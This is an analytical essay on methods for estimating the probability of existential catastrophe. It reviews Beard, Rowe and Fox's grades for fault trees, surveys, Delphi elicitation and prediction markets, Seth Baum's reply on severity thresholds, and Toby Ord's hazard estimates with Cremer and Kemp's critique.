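Two related arguments connect extinction to the chance that humans live in a computer simulation and to the existence of intelligent life elsewhere, respectively. Several publications cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate based on the second argument. Beard and colleagues found that the paper had never been published and that no version was available online.

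### Past events and toy models

Extrapolation works best when there are enough events to count. Troy Day and colleagues put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 4% a year because there had been about ten in 250 years. They called this evidence anecdotal. If pandemics occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 7% a year. This range is much narrower than Hellman could get from a single event, the Cuban missile crisis.

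An ordinary pandemic falls far short of extinction, so the analyst has to assume how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that one event in ten kills more than a million people. Under an exponential distribution, which one actuarial study used for influenza deaths, the chance that an event kills more than a billion is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for biological attacks, it is about 0.3%. A record of small events may fit both curves reasonably well.

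Analysts also interpret the same record differently. According to Beard and colleagues, existential risk researchers often cite one estimate of supervolcanic eruption frequency that many volcanologists consider too high. Two researchers estimated the chance of another solar storm like the Carrington event of 1859. One of them, Jeffrey Love, compared the results and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Lipsitch and Inglesby's dispute with Fouchier is the most extreme example.

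Toy models that combine uncertain inputs can produce ranges that are too wide or too narrow. If two independent inputs each have a 90% range, there is only a 0.25% chance that both lie below their ranges. Multiplying the two lower ends therefore gives a lower limit that is too low, and multiplying the two upper ends gives an upper limit that is too high. But the result also depends on the assumption that the world still behaves as it did when the data were collected. Fouchier thought that laboratories had become safer since then, while David Manheim, who studies biological risks, pointed to air travel, megacities and factory farming as reasons pandemics might now be worse.

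Beard and colleagues graded the method Low for rigour, uncertainty and utility. They put chains like Hellman's in the same row as asteroid frequencies, so both got the same grades. These seem right for the chains but too harsh for asteroid frequencies, which are among the best-supported numbers in the field.

### Fault trees, Bayesian networks and large models

In a fault tree, an AND gate means that every cause below it must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate means that one cause is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor fault has a 2% chance of producing a false warning of nuclear attack in a given year, and a misread exercise has a 1% chance. The OR gate gives

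$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 = 2.98\%.$$

For war to follow, the warning must also come during a crisis (2%) and the leaders must decide to launch (10%). The AND gate then gives

$$0.0298 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \approx 0.006\% \text{ a year}.$$

The method gets a Medium grade on utility mainly because the tree shows where prevention would help most. Halving the chance that leaders launch would halve the total, while ending misread exercises would cut it by only a third.

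The Low grade on uncertainty is due largely to the assumption that events are independent. If crews on high alert are three times as likely to report a false warning, the risk in the example is three times as high, but an ordinary fault tree cannot represent this. In their tree for accidental war between the United States and Russia, Barrett and colleagues treated mistaken signs of attack as independent random events. A fault tree also has no natural place to stop, because every cause has causes of its own.

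Barrett and Baum built a fault tree for a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, with six conditions that must all hold. The probability of catastrophe is 53% if each condition has a probability of 90% given the earlier ones, and 1.6% if each has a probability of 50%. The tree makes it easier to see where people disagree, but they still have to estimate the six probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) later adapted the wider family of techniques, which engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight, to advanced AI. Assessors using their framework give bands of likelihood and severity, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about the inputs.

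Bayesian networks can represent the dependence that fault trees leave out, and any fault tree can be rewritten as one. This earned them a High grade on uncertainty, but they scored Low on accessibility because the assessor must supply so many conditional probabilities. Beard and colleagues also warn that the modeller's priors can strongly affect the result when evidence is sparse. Nobody had used a network to estimate existential risk, so the grade reflects what the method could do.

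The only method with three High grades is adapting a large existing model. Examples include an influenza model that simulated a modern version of the 1918 pandemic, climate models extended to catastrophic warming, and NASA's calculations of asteroid orbits. Some authors do less work and infer the chance of an extreme outcome from a model's published error range, as Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman did for climate change. Others decide that a model is wrong in some respect and correct its output.

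Beard and colleagues are sceptical of these shortcuts. Climate models were not built to study catastrophes, so a catastrophic result is an outlier. Modellers disagree about whether to take such outliers seriously or treat them as failures of the model. Few people outside the original team may know enough to modify a model safely, which is why Beard and colleagues grade the method Very Low for accessibility.

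Beard, Rowe and Fox give the High grades to "well-executed" adaptations of large models, but mark down toy models and surveys for the way people commonly carry them out. This makes the grades hard to compare. A careful extrapolation may well be better than a careless adaptation of a climate model. Large models also tend to estimate only degrees of warming or numbers of deaths, so someone must still judge whether humanity would survive.

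### One opinion or many

The table gives individual judgments a single row, but some come with much more evidence than others. Rees and Stern gave numbers with little explanation. Clark Chapman on asteroids and John Halstead on climate engineering presented a great deal of evidence, but used no specific method to derive a probability from it. The Low/Medium grade for rigour reflects this range. Beard and colleagues graded individual judgments Very Low on uncertainty because few assessors report how unsure they are or address their biases. They note that experts often hedge by surrounding a precise number with vague language, and they suspect that people become especially biased once a figure is attributed to them.

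An assessor can publish such a judgment in an afternoon, and the media may report it widely if the assessor is famous. Beard and colleagues observe that people often accept one well-known person's estimate more readily than a group's, even when the group includes that person. They still rate the method's utility Low because these estimates are narrow and scientists give them little weight.

The case for surveying more people goes back to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, a majority of 11 people will be right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem therefore supports larger surveys only if people are more likely to be right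 than wrong, which nobody can confirm for extinction. Independence is also doubtful, because many of these surveys took place at conferences and people in the field know one another.

Medians can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three respondents give these invented answers:

| Respondent | Superintelligence arrives | Extinction if it does | Extinction from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
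| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Each respondent's answers are consistent, but multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, nearly three times the median in the last column. Combining published medians may therefore produce a number that hardly anyone in the survey believes.

Surveys scored Medium for rigour and Low for uncertainty and utility. Beard and colleagues call the AI survey by Katja Grace and colleagues an "honourable exception" to the general lack of care over sampling and statistics.

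### Weighting the experts or improving their answers

Some organisers give better judges more weight. In the "classical" method of the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions whose answers the organiser knows or can soon find out, and the estimates of those who do well count for more in the average. Several studies have found that this beats a simple average, though at least one critic disputes it. Suitable test questions are hard to find for existential risk. Skill at predicting next year's AI results might carry over to predictions about the end of the century, but no one has shown that it does.

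Other kinds of weighting also have problems. Experts can rate each other, but studies suggest that these ratings have little to do with accuracy. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts on ice sheets the same questions about sea-level rise two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. Giving more weight to experts whose answers stayed the same would reward stable judgment, but it would also penalise anyone who had learned something since. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters among more than 2,000 volunteers, weighted people by their past scores. Beard, Rowe and Fox rated weighted aggregation no better than an ordinary survey on any criterion and worse on accessibility.

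Enhanced solicitation tries to improve the answers themselves. The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works in rounds:

1. Each expert answers the questions separately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons.
3. Experts with extreme answers must justify them.
4. Everyone may revise, and the process repeats, ideally until the group converges.

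Anonymity in the Delphi method stops participants from deferring to a famous expert, but the repeated rounds still put pressure on them to agree. An expert with an unusual view has to do extra work to defend it, so convergence may partly reflect fatigue. A newer procedure, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), does not aim for consensus. Participants debate their estimates directly, then submit final ones anonymously, and the organiser combines these. That seems better suited to existential risk, where lasting disagreement is useful information. Neither procedure corrects a biased choice of experts, and discussion can push groups towards more extreme positions.

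The Delphi technique does not always produce agreement. Rowe and Beard describe a study in which experts estimated how often hepatitis C patients move from one stage of the disease to another. Their answers remained too far apart to yield precise probabilities. An honest report that experts disagree is useful in a field where people routinely overstate their confidence, even if it may count as a failure in public health.

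An organiser can also improve answers while asking the questions. Manheim interviewed specialists in infectious disease about the chance that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many were unused to thinking in probabilities, and some denied that such a disease was possible. He pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had them describe what such a disease would be like. By the end, only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop it. The result is impressive, but an interviewer who argues against zero may push estimates up as well as make them more thoughtful. The experts would not let him quote them because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

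Beard and colleagues give enhanced solicitation some of the best grades in their table, although there was very little practice to judge. They say that nobody had yet used the Delphi technique to quantify existential risk. Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which they cite for a related procedure, is a weak example of structured elicitation. Beard and colleagues note that it did not involve several rounds of estimates, and they later recommend the Delphi technique or IDEA for any update because the report lacked a transparent method for arriving at its probabilities. There was no large structured exercise until the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament in 2022.

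### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders who know more can profit by correcting the price. This has worked well for short-term questions, but prices for distant events are unreliable, and one likely reason is that traders forgo interest while they wait. At 4% a year, 31 cents grows to a dollar in thirty years, so a trader should pay no more than 31 cents for a contract certain to pay a dollar then. Beard and colleagues suggest that a philanthropist could compensate traders for the lost interest.

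Bets on extinction have the added problem that no winner could collect. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed letting people buy and sell places in survival shelters, which would be valuable during a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. These could pay out normally, but someone would still have to estimate how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

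The table's only example of a prediction market is the Metaculus question on extinction by 2100, where the median among 96 participants was 1% in February 2018. Rowe and Beard say the site combines users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records. This is closer to weighted aggregation, which Beard and colleagues say nobody had used for existential risk. The table therefore contains no real prediction market on extinction.

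### How the grades changed in two years

Rowe and Beard had published a similar table in 2018. Six of its rows have a close counterpart in the 2020 version:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Simplicity, later accessibility | Communication, later utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High → Low | Low → Low | High → High | Medium → Low |
| Individual opinion | Low → Low/Medium | High → Very Low | High → High | High → Low |
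| Surveys | Medium → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium | High → Low |
| Weighting by performance | High → Low/Medium | High → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |
| Delphi, later enhanced solicitation | High → High/Medium | High → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low |

Fifteen of the 24 grades fell between 2018 and 2020, and one rose. Much of the difference comes from changed definitions, since no new evidence about the methods could explain changes this large in two years. Extrapolation had its own row in 2018 but shared one with toy models in 2020. In 2018, the criterion for handling uncertainty was partly whether a method could produce a useful result when uncertainty is high, and a person can always produce a number. In 2020, the criterion was whether a method reports uncertainty and counters bias,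 and an unexplained guess does neither.

Definitions explain less of the fall in performance weighting's grades, from High to Low on uncertainty and from High to Low/Medium on rigour. The 2018 paper rated it High on both, while also saying that it was not well suited to existential risk. The earlier grades apparently described the method in general, and the later ones its use on existential risk. The later approach is more helpful to anyone choosing a method, but the change shows how much a grade depends on this decision, which the table does not display.

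Beard and colleagues call their framework informal, which is fair because the grades are the pooled opinions of a few evaluators, who differed slightly over weighted aggregation. By their own standards, pooled opinion deserves Medium for rigour and Low for uncertainty. A stronger test would be to give the same definitions to outside raters and publish the spread of their grades.

The Delphi technique and its relatives rank above surveys on rigour, and surveys above individual opinion, in both the 2018 and 2020 tables, so the recommendation to use more structured elicitation holds under either. Extrapolation ranked above surveys on rigour in 2018 but below them in 2020, so the choice between those two methods depends on which table one accepts.

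### How much of the literature rests on opinion

Independently of its grades, the article found that 45% of the 66 sources relied at least partly on the personal judgment of the author or someone else, without tying it directly to particular models, data or analytical arguments. These included every source on AI. One of them was a fault tree model by Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, so a formal structure does not remove the need for opinion.

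About 30 of the 66 sources used opinion, including surveys and organised panels as well as individual guesses, and some of them used it for only part of the calculation. This count does not support the claim, sometimes made, that most existential risk estimates are personal judgment with little documentation.

The share would probably be even lower if each publication counted once. Twelve of the 66 numbers do not appear in the article's notes, and most of them may come from Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which had ten entries in the 2018 catalogue. If so, and if the 45% includes those entries, that report and the Oxford survey would supply about half of the thirty numbers that make up the 45%. Counting each of the two publications once would lower the share to about a third.

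Not all of the other 55% are well-founded estimates of extinction. They include doomsday arguments, and many of the data-based sources cover events such as solar storms and asteroid strikes, which humanity would usually survive. More than 45% of the estimates of extinction itself probably rest on opinion, and all of the ones for AI did.

Beard and colleagues put more emphasis on another conclusion, that researchers keep citing poorly executed estimates when better ones exist. They did not count how often each estimate was cited, so this conclusion rests on their knowledge of the field. *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post that introduced the collection in April 2020, provides a little outside support. The collection's compiler had seen the 2008 survey's figures many times but had never come across most of the estimates in the article's appendix. This is one reader's experience,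 though that reader had looked for such numbers. It also does not show that the unfamiliar estimates were better, and many of them answer narrower questions.

### Reputation and remedies

Stating a range or writing down the reasoning would have fixed many of the faults with little extra work. Beard and colleagues think that researchers don't do this mainly because they want to protect their reputations. An author who admits uncertainty may seem less credible, and one who shows every step gives critics something to attack. Hellman drew detailed criticism of his published steps, while Rees, who gave even odds without explanation, did not. Beard and colleagues present no survey or interviews to support their explanation, and habit and lack of training might account for much of the behaviour.

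Training is one of the remedies, and Beard and colleagues cite evidence that most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably within a few hours. Trainees typically answer factual questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, then check whether about nine in ten do. Most people's ranges are far too narrow at first. In a separate study, one hour of training in probability noticeably improved forecasts of world events.

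This training should help with overconfidence, but it can't do much to improve estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose a trainee assigns 1% to each of a hundred events and one of them happens. The estimates would look perfectly calibrated, but if the true probability of each event were 2%, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing no more than one. Checking whether someone can tell a probability of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000 would take thousands of questions.

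The other main remedy, which Rowe and Beard had already proposed, is to follow the IPCC in stating likelihood and confidence separately. The scale for likelihood has seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |

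In 2013, for example, the IPCC judged with "medium confidence" that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. This tells readers both the probability and how far to rely on it. Under such a system, Stern could have kept his 0.1% a year and marked it as low confidence, which might have discouraged people from quoting it as a finding.

A single level of confidence for both evidence and agreement works well in climate science, because experts mostly agree where measurements and models are good. In a small field whose members read the same books and attend the same conferences, experts can easily agree even when the evidence is weak. If every specialist at a workshop gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, they would agree completely, but the evidence would be no stronger than before. Researchers who estimate existential risk would do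 better to rate evidence and agreement separately.

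## The dispute with Seth Baum over severity, effort and use, 2020

Baum had co-written two of the models in Beard, Rowe and Fox's collection, the fault trees for accidental nuclear war and for superintelligent AI. GCRI called their article excellent in its summary of his reply, and most of the reply builds on the article. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, welcomed the reply and said they broadly agreed with it. However, Baum's first point implies that most of the numbers they had collected do not measure existential risk.

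### Severity as part of the probability

In their original article, Beard and colleagues had defined the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and said that they would examine only methods for estimating the probability. Baum answered that this division does not work for existential catastrophe. A nuclear war counts as one only if its harm reaches the severity threshold, so the probability already includes a judgment about severity:

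$$P(\text{existential catastrophe from } E) = P(E)\,P(S \ge S_T \mid E).$$

Here *E* is the event, *S* is the harm it does and *S*ₜ is the threshold. If several such events are rare and separate, the total risk is approximately the sum of their products:

$$P(\text{existential catastrophe}) \approx \sum_i P(E_i)\,P(S_i \ge S_T \mid E_i).$$

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year. If 1% of such wars led to the collapse of civilisation, the existential risk would be 0.01% a year, or about 1% over a century. If half of them did, it would be 0.5% a year, or about 39% over a century. An analyst could spend years studying the history of nuclear crises and establish the annual 1% beyond dispute, but still not know which estimate of existential risk was closer to the truth.

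Expected severity can't replace the second factor. A kind of war that always kills 10% of humanity has about the same expected severity as one that kills everyone in one case out of ten and hardly anyone in the rest, but only the latter can cause extinction.

Baum estimates the second factor by setting out a probability distribution for the harm and calculating how much of it lies above the threshold. The threshold may also be unknown. Suppose a nuclear war would have a 30% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity and a 2% chance of killing at least half, and an analyst thinks the threshold for civilisation's collapse is equally likely to be at either level. The second factor is then the average of the two probabilities, 16%. Better models of fire and smoke might narrow the range of likely deaths, but they would not show how many deaths a modern economy can survive. The threshold is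 a problem even for estimates of asteroid risk, although astronomers can calculate asteroids' orbits. In *Academic Publications*, Baum describes asteroid collision as the best understood of the global catastrophic risks, but adds that his 2018 paper on the catastrophe threshold shows it is "not so well-understood after all".

Slow catastrophes fit the formula badly. A war starts on a particular day, but climate change has no such date, and people adapt, migrate and cut emissions while it is under way. An analyst has to choose some level of warming to count as the event, and the harm at that level depends on how fast the world reaches it. Some routes to an existential outcome may not pass through a recognisable catastrophe at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of people permanently losing meaningful control through gradual institutional change. Its calculation therefore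 has a second branch. If *C* is a specified catastrophe and *X* an existential outcome,

$$P(X) = P(C)\,P(X \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(X \mid \neg C).$$

An estimate that covers only sudden disasters leaves out the second term.

Simultaneous catastrophes cause a different difficulty, because the second factor for one hazard then depends on the others. If the world needs twenty years to recover from a pandemic, and some other disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 18% chance that it will happen before the recovery is complete. Baum and two colleagues had described a worse case in a 2013 paper on "double catastrophe", in which governments are cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, the survivors would also have to cope with a rapid rise in temperature. The chance that a pandemic ends in collapse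 would then depend partly on climate policy.

Beard and colleagues had similarly written in their article that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to limit the damage. Most of the estimates they graded cover only the triggering event.

### What the collected numbers measure

Baum concluded that most of the studies in the article do not quantify the probability of existential catastrophe as Beard and colleagues define it, because they never estimate whether the harm would exceed the collapse of civilisation. For influenza, the 4% a year from Troy Day and colleagues covers only the probability that a pandemic occurs. None of the ten or so pandemics behind that figure brought down civilisation, but with so few cases, the record alone is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of collapse per pandemic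 anywhere from zero to about 26%, and so with an existential risk of up to about 1% a year. Hardly anyone believes in a risk that high, but the reasons for rejecting it rest on other evidence.

Beard and colleagues have a defence of their wording. Their broad definition would include a nuclear war whatever its outcome, their title refers to existential hazards, and they had warned readers that the severity of some events was "still to be determined". But a definition that admits any catastrophe people associate with collapse has no real threshold for severity, and they still presented the numbers as estimates of existential risk. Baum is right about the substance, so the grades Beard and colleagues gave mostly apply to estimates of how often dangerous events happen. A High for an adapted influenza model, for example, does not measure how well anyone can estimate what a terrible pandemic would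 do to civilisation.

Unclear labels create a similar problem. Simpson described the result of his doomsday calculation as a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% a year over the coming century. Aird (2020), who compiled the database of estimates published that April, noted that Beard and colleagues seemed to read this as a risk of extinction. If only one global catastrophe in a hundred led to extinction, the extinction risk would be 0.002% a year. Their reading does fit the calculation better than Simpson's own phrase, because his formula gives the chance that humanity ends before a certain number of further births, but readers couldn't tell this from the figure and its label.

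Aird kept three kinds of estimate on separate sheets: unconditional existential risks, conditional ones and less extreme disasters. This makes it much harder to mistake the chance of a war for the chance of extinction. One entry shows how little evidence there can be for the severity of a catastrophe. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, started from an annual probability of nuclear war based on the fault tree by Barrett and colleagues. He multiplied it by the share of humanity's future potential that such a war would destroy, which he took from a survey sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger. The result was a loss of about 0.29% of future potential a year. Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%.

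Some researchers have studied the aftermath separately. Luisa Rodriguez examined the chance that a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, leaving aside the chance of the original catastrophe and outcomes such as permanent stagnation. Estimating the probability of extinction from nuclear war then means multiplying the chance of war, the chance of collapse if there is a war, and the chance of extinction if there is a collapse. With invented values of 1% a year, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.001% a year. Evidence about the last two is scarce, but separating the probabilities lets readers see which of them a given study covers.

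In their answer to Baum, Beard and colleagues raised a concern about the threshold, noting that a term like "existential catastrophe" can be normative (it includes a judgment about what is good or bad) as well as non-normative. Whether humanity has permanently lost its potential is partly a matter of values, unlike whether half of humanity has died, and Greaves has shown that philosophers can define that loss in several ways.

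Two analysts might agree that there is a 5% chance of a stable world government that keeps everyone fed and healthy but permanently forbids settling other planets. They might also agree on every other fact about the future. If only one of them regards this outcome as an existential catastrophe, their estimates of existential risk will differ by five percentage points. *Democratising Risk* goes further and argues that any definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. It recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction.

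This is a serious difficulty for anyone using Bostrom's definition, but it does not excuse the original article. Beard and colleagues could have chosen a factual threshold, such as the collapse of civilisation, and applied Baum's formula to that. Factual thresholds also vary widely, so authors have to state which one they are using. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one definition of global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many. Baum was not always strict about this either, and in a letter to GCRI's supporters he called existential catastrophe "roughly synonymous with global catastrophe". That is true if both terms mean the collapse of civilisation, as they often do in his work, but badly wrong if "global catastrophe" means 10 million deaths.

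### Effort and quality

Baum's second point came from the table of ratings. He noticed that methods with good grades for rigour, uncertainty and utility, three criteria that describe the quality of a method's results, tended to have poor grades for accessibility, and vice versa.

Anyone can check this by turning the grades into numbers, with Very Low as 1, Low as 2, Medium as 3 and High as 4, and split grades halfway between. The quality score is the sum of the three quality grades, so it can run from 3 to 12:

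| Accessibility | Quality scores |
|---|---|
| High | Analytical arguments 3, individual judgment 5.5, extrapolation and toy models 6 |
| Medium | Surveys 7, prediction markets 7, fault trees 8 |
| Low | Weighted aggregation 6.5, enhanced solicitation 9.5, Bayesian networks 10.5 |
| Very Low | Adapted large models 12 |

Accessibility and quality have a very strong negative rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would mean the two orders were exact opposites. Weighted aggregation is the one clear exception, because it is hard to carry out but scores below every method of medium difficulty. Without it, the correlation is −0.97.

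The grades are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. Nothing in the article implies that the step from Low to Medium is as large as the step from Medium to High, so adding the grades up is questionable. A comparison that needs no addition gives the same answer. In 33 of the 36 pairs of methods with different accessibility grades, the harder method is at least as good on all three quality criteria and better on at least one. The other three pairs all involve weighted aggregation, which does worse than surveys, prediction markets and fault trees.

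So Baum described the table correctly, but the table may not reflect the real relationship between difficulty and quality. The same few people gave all the grades, and they may have expected demanding methods to be better. Their 2018 grades show a weaker trend. Of the six methods with a close counterpart in both tables, the three easiest scored 9, 9 and 10 for quality in 2018, the two of medium difficulty scored 9 and 11, and the Delphi technique, the hardest, scored 12. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, because researchers soon abandon methods that are both laborious and poor, leaving few for a review to include. Weighted aggregation probably stayed on the list because it works well in fields where people can test forecasters on similar questions.

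Baum concluded that there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". He added that a method becomes easier with experience, and gave GCRI's own work with fault trees and event trees as an example. (An event tree works forwards from an initial event to its possible outcomes.) This suggests that part of the effort is needed only once, so a specialised group can spread it over many studies. A philosopher who needs a number for a single paper can't do that, and would do better to work with such a group or leave the number out.

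Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off but replied that researchers could easily make their work both more rigorous and more accessible. The two positions are compatible, because Baum was comparing methods, while Beard and colleagues were thinking largely of how well people carry out a given method. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom could have reported in one sentence how many people answered their 2008 survey and what fields they worked in. The survey still wouldn't have been a Delphi study, but readers could have judged it much better. In their original article, Beard and colleagues had even suggested that writing out the reasoning behind a judgment may make it easier to reach.

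Baum's first point helps show the limit of such quick improvements. An assessor can state a range and list her assumptions in an afternoon, but she can't find out that quickly whether farming would survive a nuclear war. If that is the main uncertainty, a range that reflects it will be very wide.

### When a number is worth having

Baum's third point was that quantifying a risk is arguably important only when the result could affect a decision. An earlier article, *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019), gave the example of switching off the light when leaving a room. This saves money, very slightly reduces global warming and takes almost no effort, so it is clearly a good idea whatever the probability of a climate catastrophe.

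Numbers become useful when an action reduces one danger and increases another. Nuclear power, one of Baum's examples, can limit warming but may help more states acquire nuclear weapons. He also cites restrictions on advanced AI, which might prevent a catastrophe but could also block benefits, including protection against other catastrophes. Nuclear disarmament, another of his examples, might make major wars less destructive but more frequent.

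Rough figures may be enough even then. Suppose that with nuclear weapons there is a 0.5% chance of a major war each year, and that 20% of such wars would bring down civilisation, so the existential risk is 0.1% a year. Suppose also that without the weapons only 1% of major wars would bring down civilisation. Disarmament then reduces the risk unless it makes major war at least twenty times as likely. An analyst who could show that it would make war two to five times as likely could conclude that it reduces existential risk, without knowing the annual chance of war precisely. The calculation leaves out deaths in additional conventional wars, which a government would also have to weigh.

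Analysts can also estimate in advance whether a study is worth its cost. Anthony Barrett developed a method for this in a 2017 paper, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists under *Risk & Decision Analysis*. The method measures the value of information, meaning how much doing the research first would improve a decision.

A simple invented case shows the principle. A foundation can spend its whole budget on project A, which would certainly reduce existential risk by one in a million, or on project B, which has a 20% chance of reducing it by four in a million and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. B's average is 0.8 in a million, so the foundation should choose A. If a study could reveal beforehand whether B works, the foundation would choose B in a fifth of cases and A in the rest, for an average of

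$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6 \text{ in a million}.$$

If the benefits are proportional to the money spent, the study is worth paying for as long as it costs less than 37.5% of the budget. But if B could reduce the risk by at most 0.9 in a million, the foundation would choose A whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

This supports Baum's rule, though the rule excludes fewer estimates than it might seem to. In his 2019 article, Baum says that one of the decisions that need numbers is how to divide policymakers' attention and philanthropic money between global catastrophes and other problems. Most published estimates of existential risk bear on that decision in some way. Beard and colleagues had similarly argued that setting priorities requires quantification. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) goes further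 by putting a monetary value on reducing all the non-natural risks, so that people can compare doing so with other uses of money.

Baum also thought that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number. For example, he built a model with Robert de Neufville and Barrett of 14 ways a nuclear war could start, and they collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one, but they published no overall probability. One incident was the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, which could have caused a war only if someone with the authority to launch had received the warning and acted on it within the 38 minutes before the correction. An official can use that information to improve warning systems without knowing the annual chance of war.

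The people with the most power over existential risks may not be interested in analysing or reducing them. According to Baum, the leaders of nuclear-armed states tend not to think about their decisions in terms of risk analysis, and analysts do much of this work because they themselves care about catastrophes. His group therefore also looks for measures that serve goals decision-makers already have, much as specialists in natural hazards include disaster protection in plans for economic development. A better estimate of existential risk adds little if a government would adopt a measure for other reasons.

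Beard and colleagues replied that the kinds of probability claim that are appropriate depend on the context. This builds on Rowe and Beard's point that an estimate can serve prediction, prioritisation or coordination. Considering context would also reveal a mistake that Baum's rule would miss. Stern's 0.1% a year satisfies the rule, because the discount rate affects how much a government should spend on preventing climate change, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a forecast of extinction. Aird left the figure out of the database and noted that Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

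## Evidence for natural, climate, biological and nuclear risks reviewed again, 2021 to 2026

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, a few months too late for Beard, Rowe and Fox to consider it. Ord gave a personal estimate of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and later reviewers keep returning to these figures. Aird copied them into the database of estimates:

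| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
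| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Like Bostrom, Ord counted extinction, permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. He told readers that his estimates were meant to show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

That margin looks far too narrow. In a reply to the book, James Fodor put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor asked readers not to take his number very seriously either. He was estimating extinction alone, but the different definitions can hardly explain a gap that large.

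AI, engineered pandemics and the two miscellaneous rows have the least data but make up about 98% of the total. If the figures for nuclear war and climate change were both ten times higher, the total would rise by less than two percentage points, so decades of research on nuclear winter and global warming have almost no effect on the one in six estimate.

In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the evidence for each hazard, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is close to the 19% from the 2008 Oxford survey. This similarity is weak support for Ord's total because he worked at the institute that ran the survey, and Aird warns that many of the people who made such estimates had probably seen one another's.

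### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote that it was unclear how anyone could check the accuracy of Ord's estimates. They also doubted that his method justified the scientific credibility that lay readers attach to numbers. These criticisms are fair, because Ord explained some of his reasoning but not enough for a reader to reconstruct most of the table.

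They also objected that the field treats risk as a list of hazards. Disaster researchers and the IPCC also look at exposure (who is in harm's way), vulnerability (how badly the hazard would hurt them) and response (what people do about it, which can make things worse). Ord's table has one row per hazard, but he considered indirect effects elsewhere. He guessed that guaranteed peace between the great powers this century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. That is roughly 1.7 percentage points, or seventeen times his estimate of the risk from nuclear war.

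Cremer and Kemp also argued that speculative hazards tend to rank above well-studied ones because there is less evidence to constrain the stories people tell about them. They expected that a field looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone would "end up writing science fiction". The warning is useful, but a hazard can be large even when there is little data on it. A ranking of dangers by data quality in 1944 would have left out nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suggested a plausibility threshold to exclude the most far-fetched risks, but setting that threshold would also require judgment.

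### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

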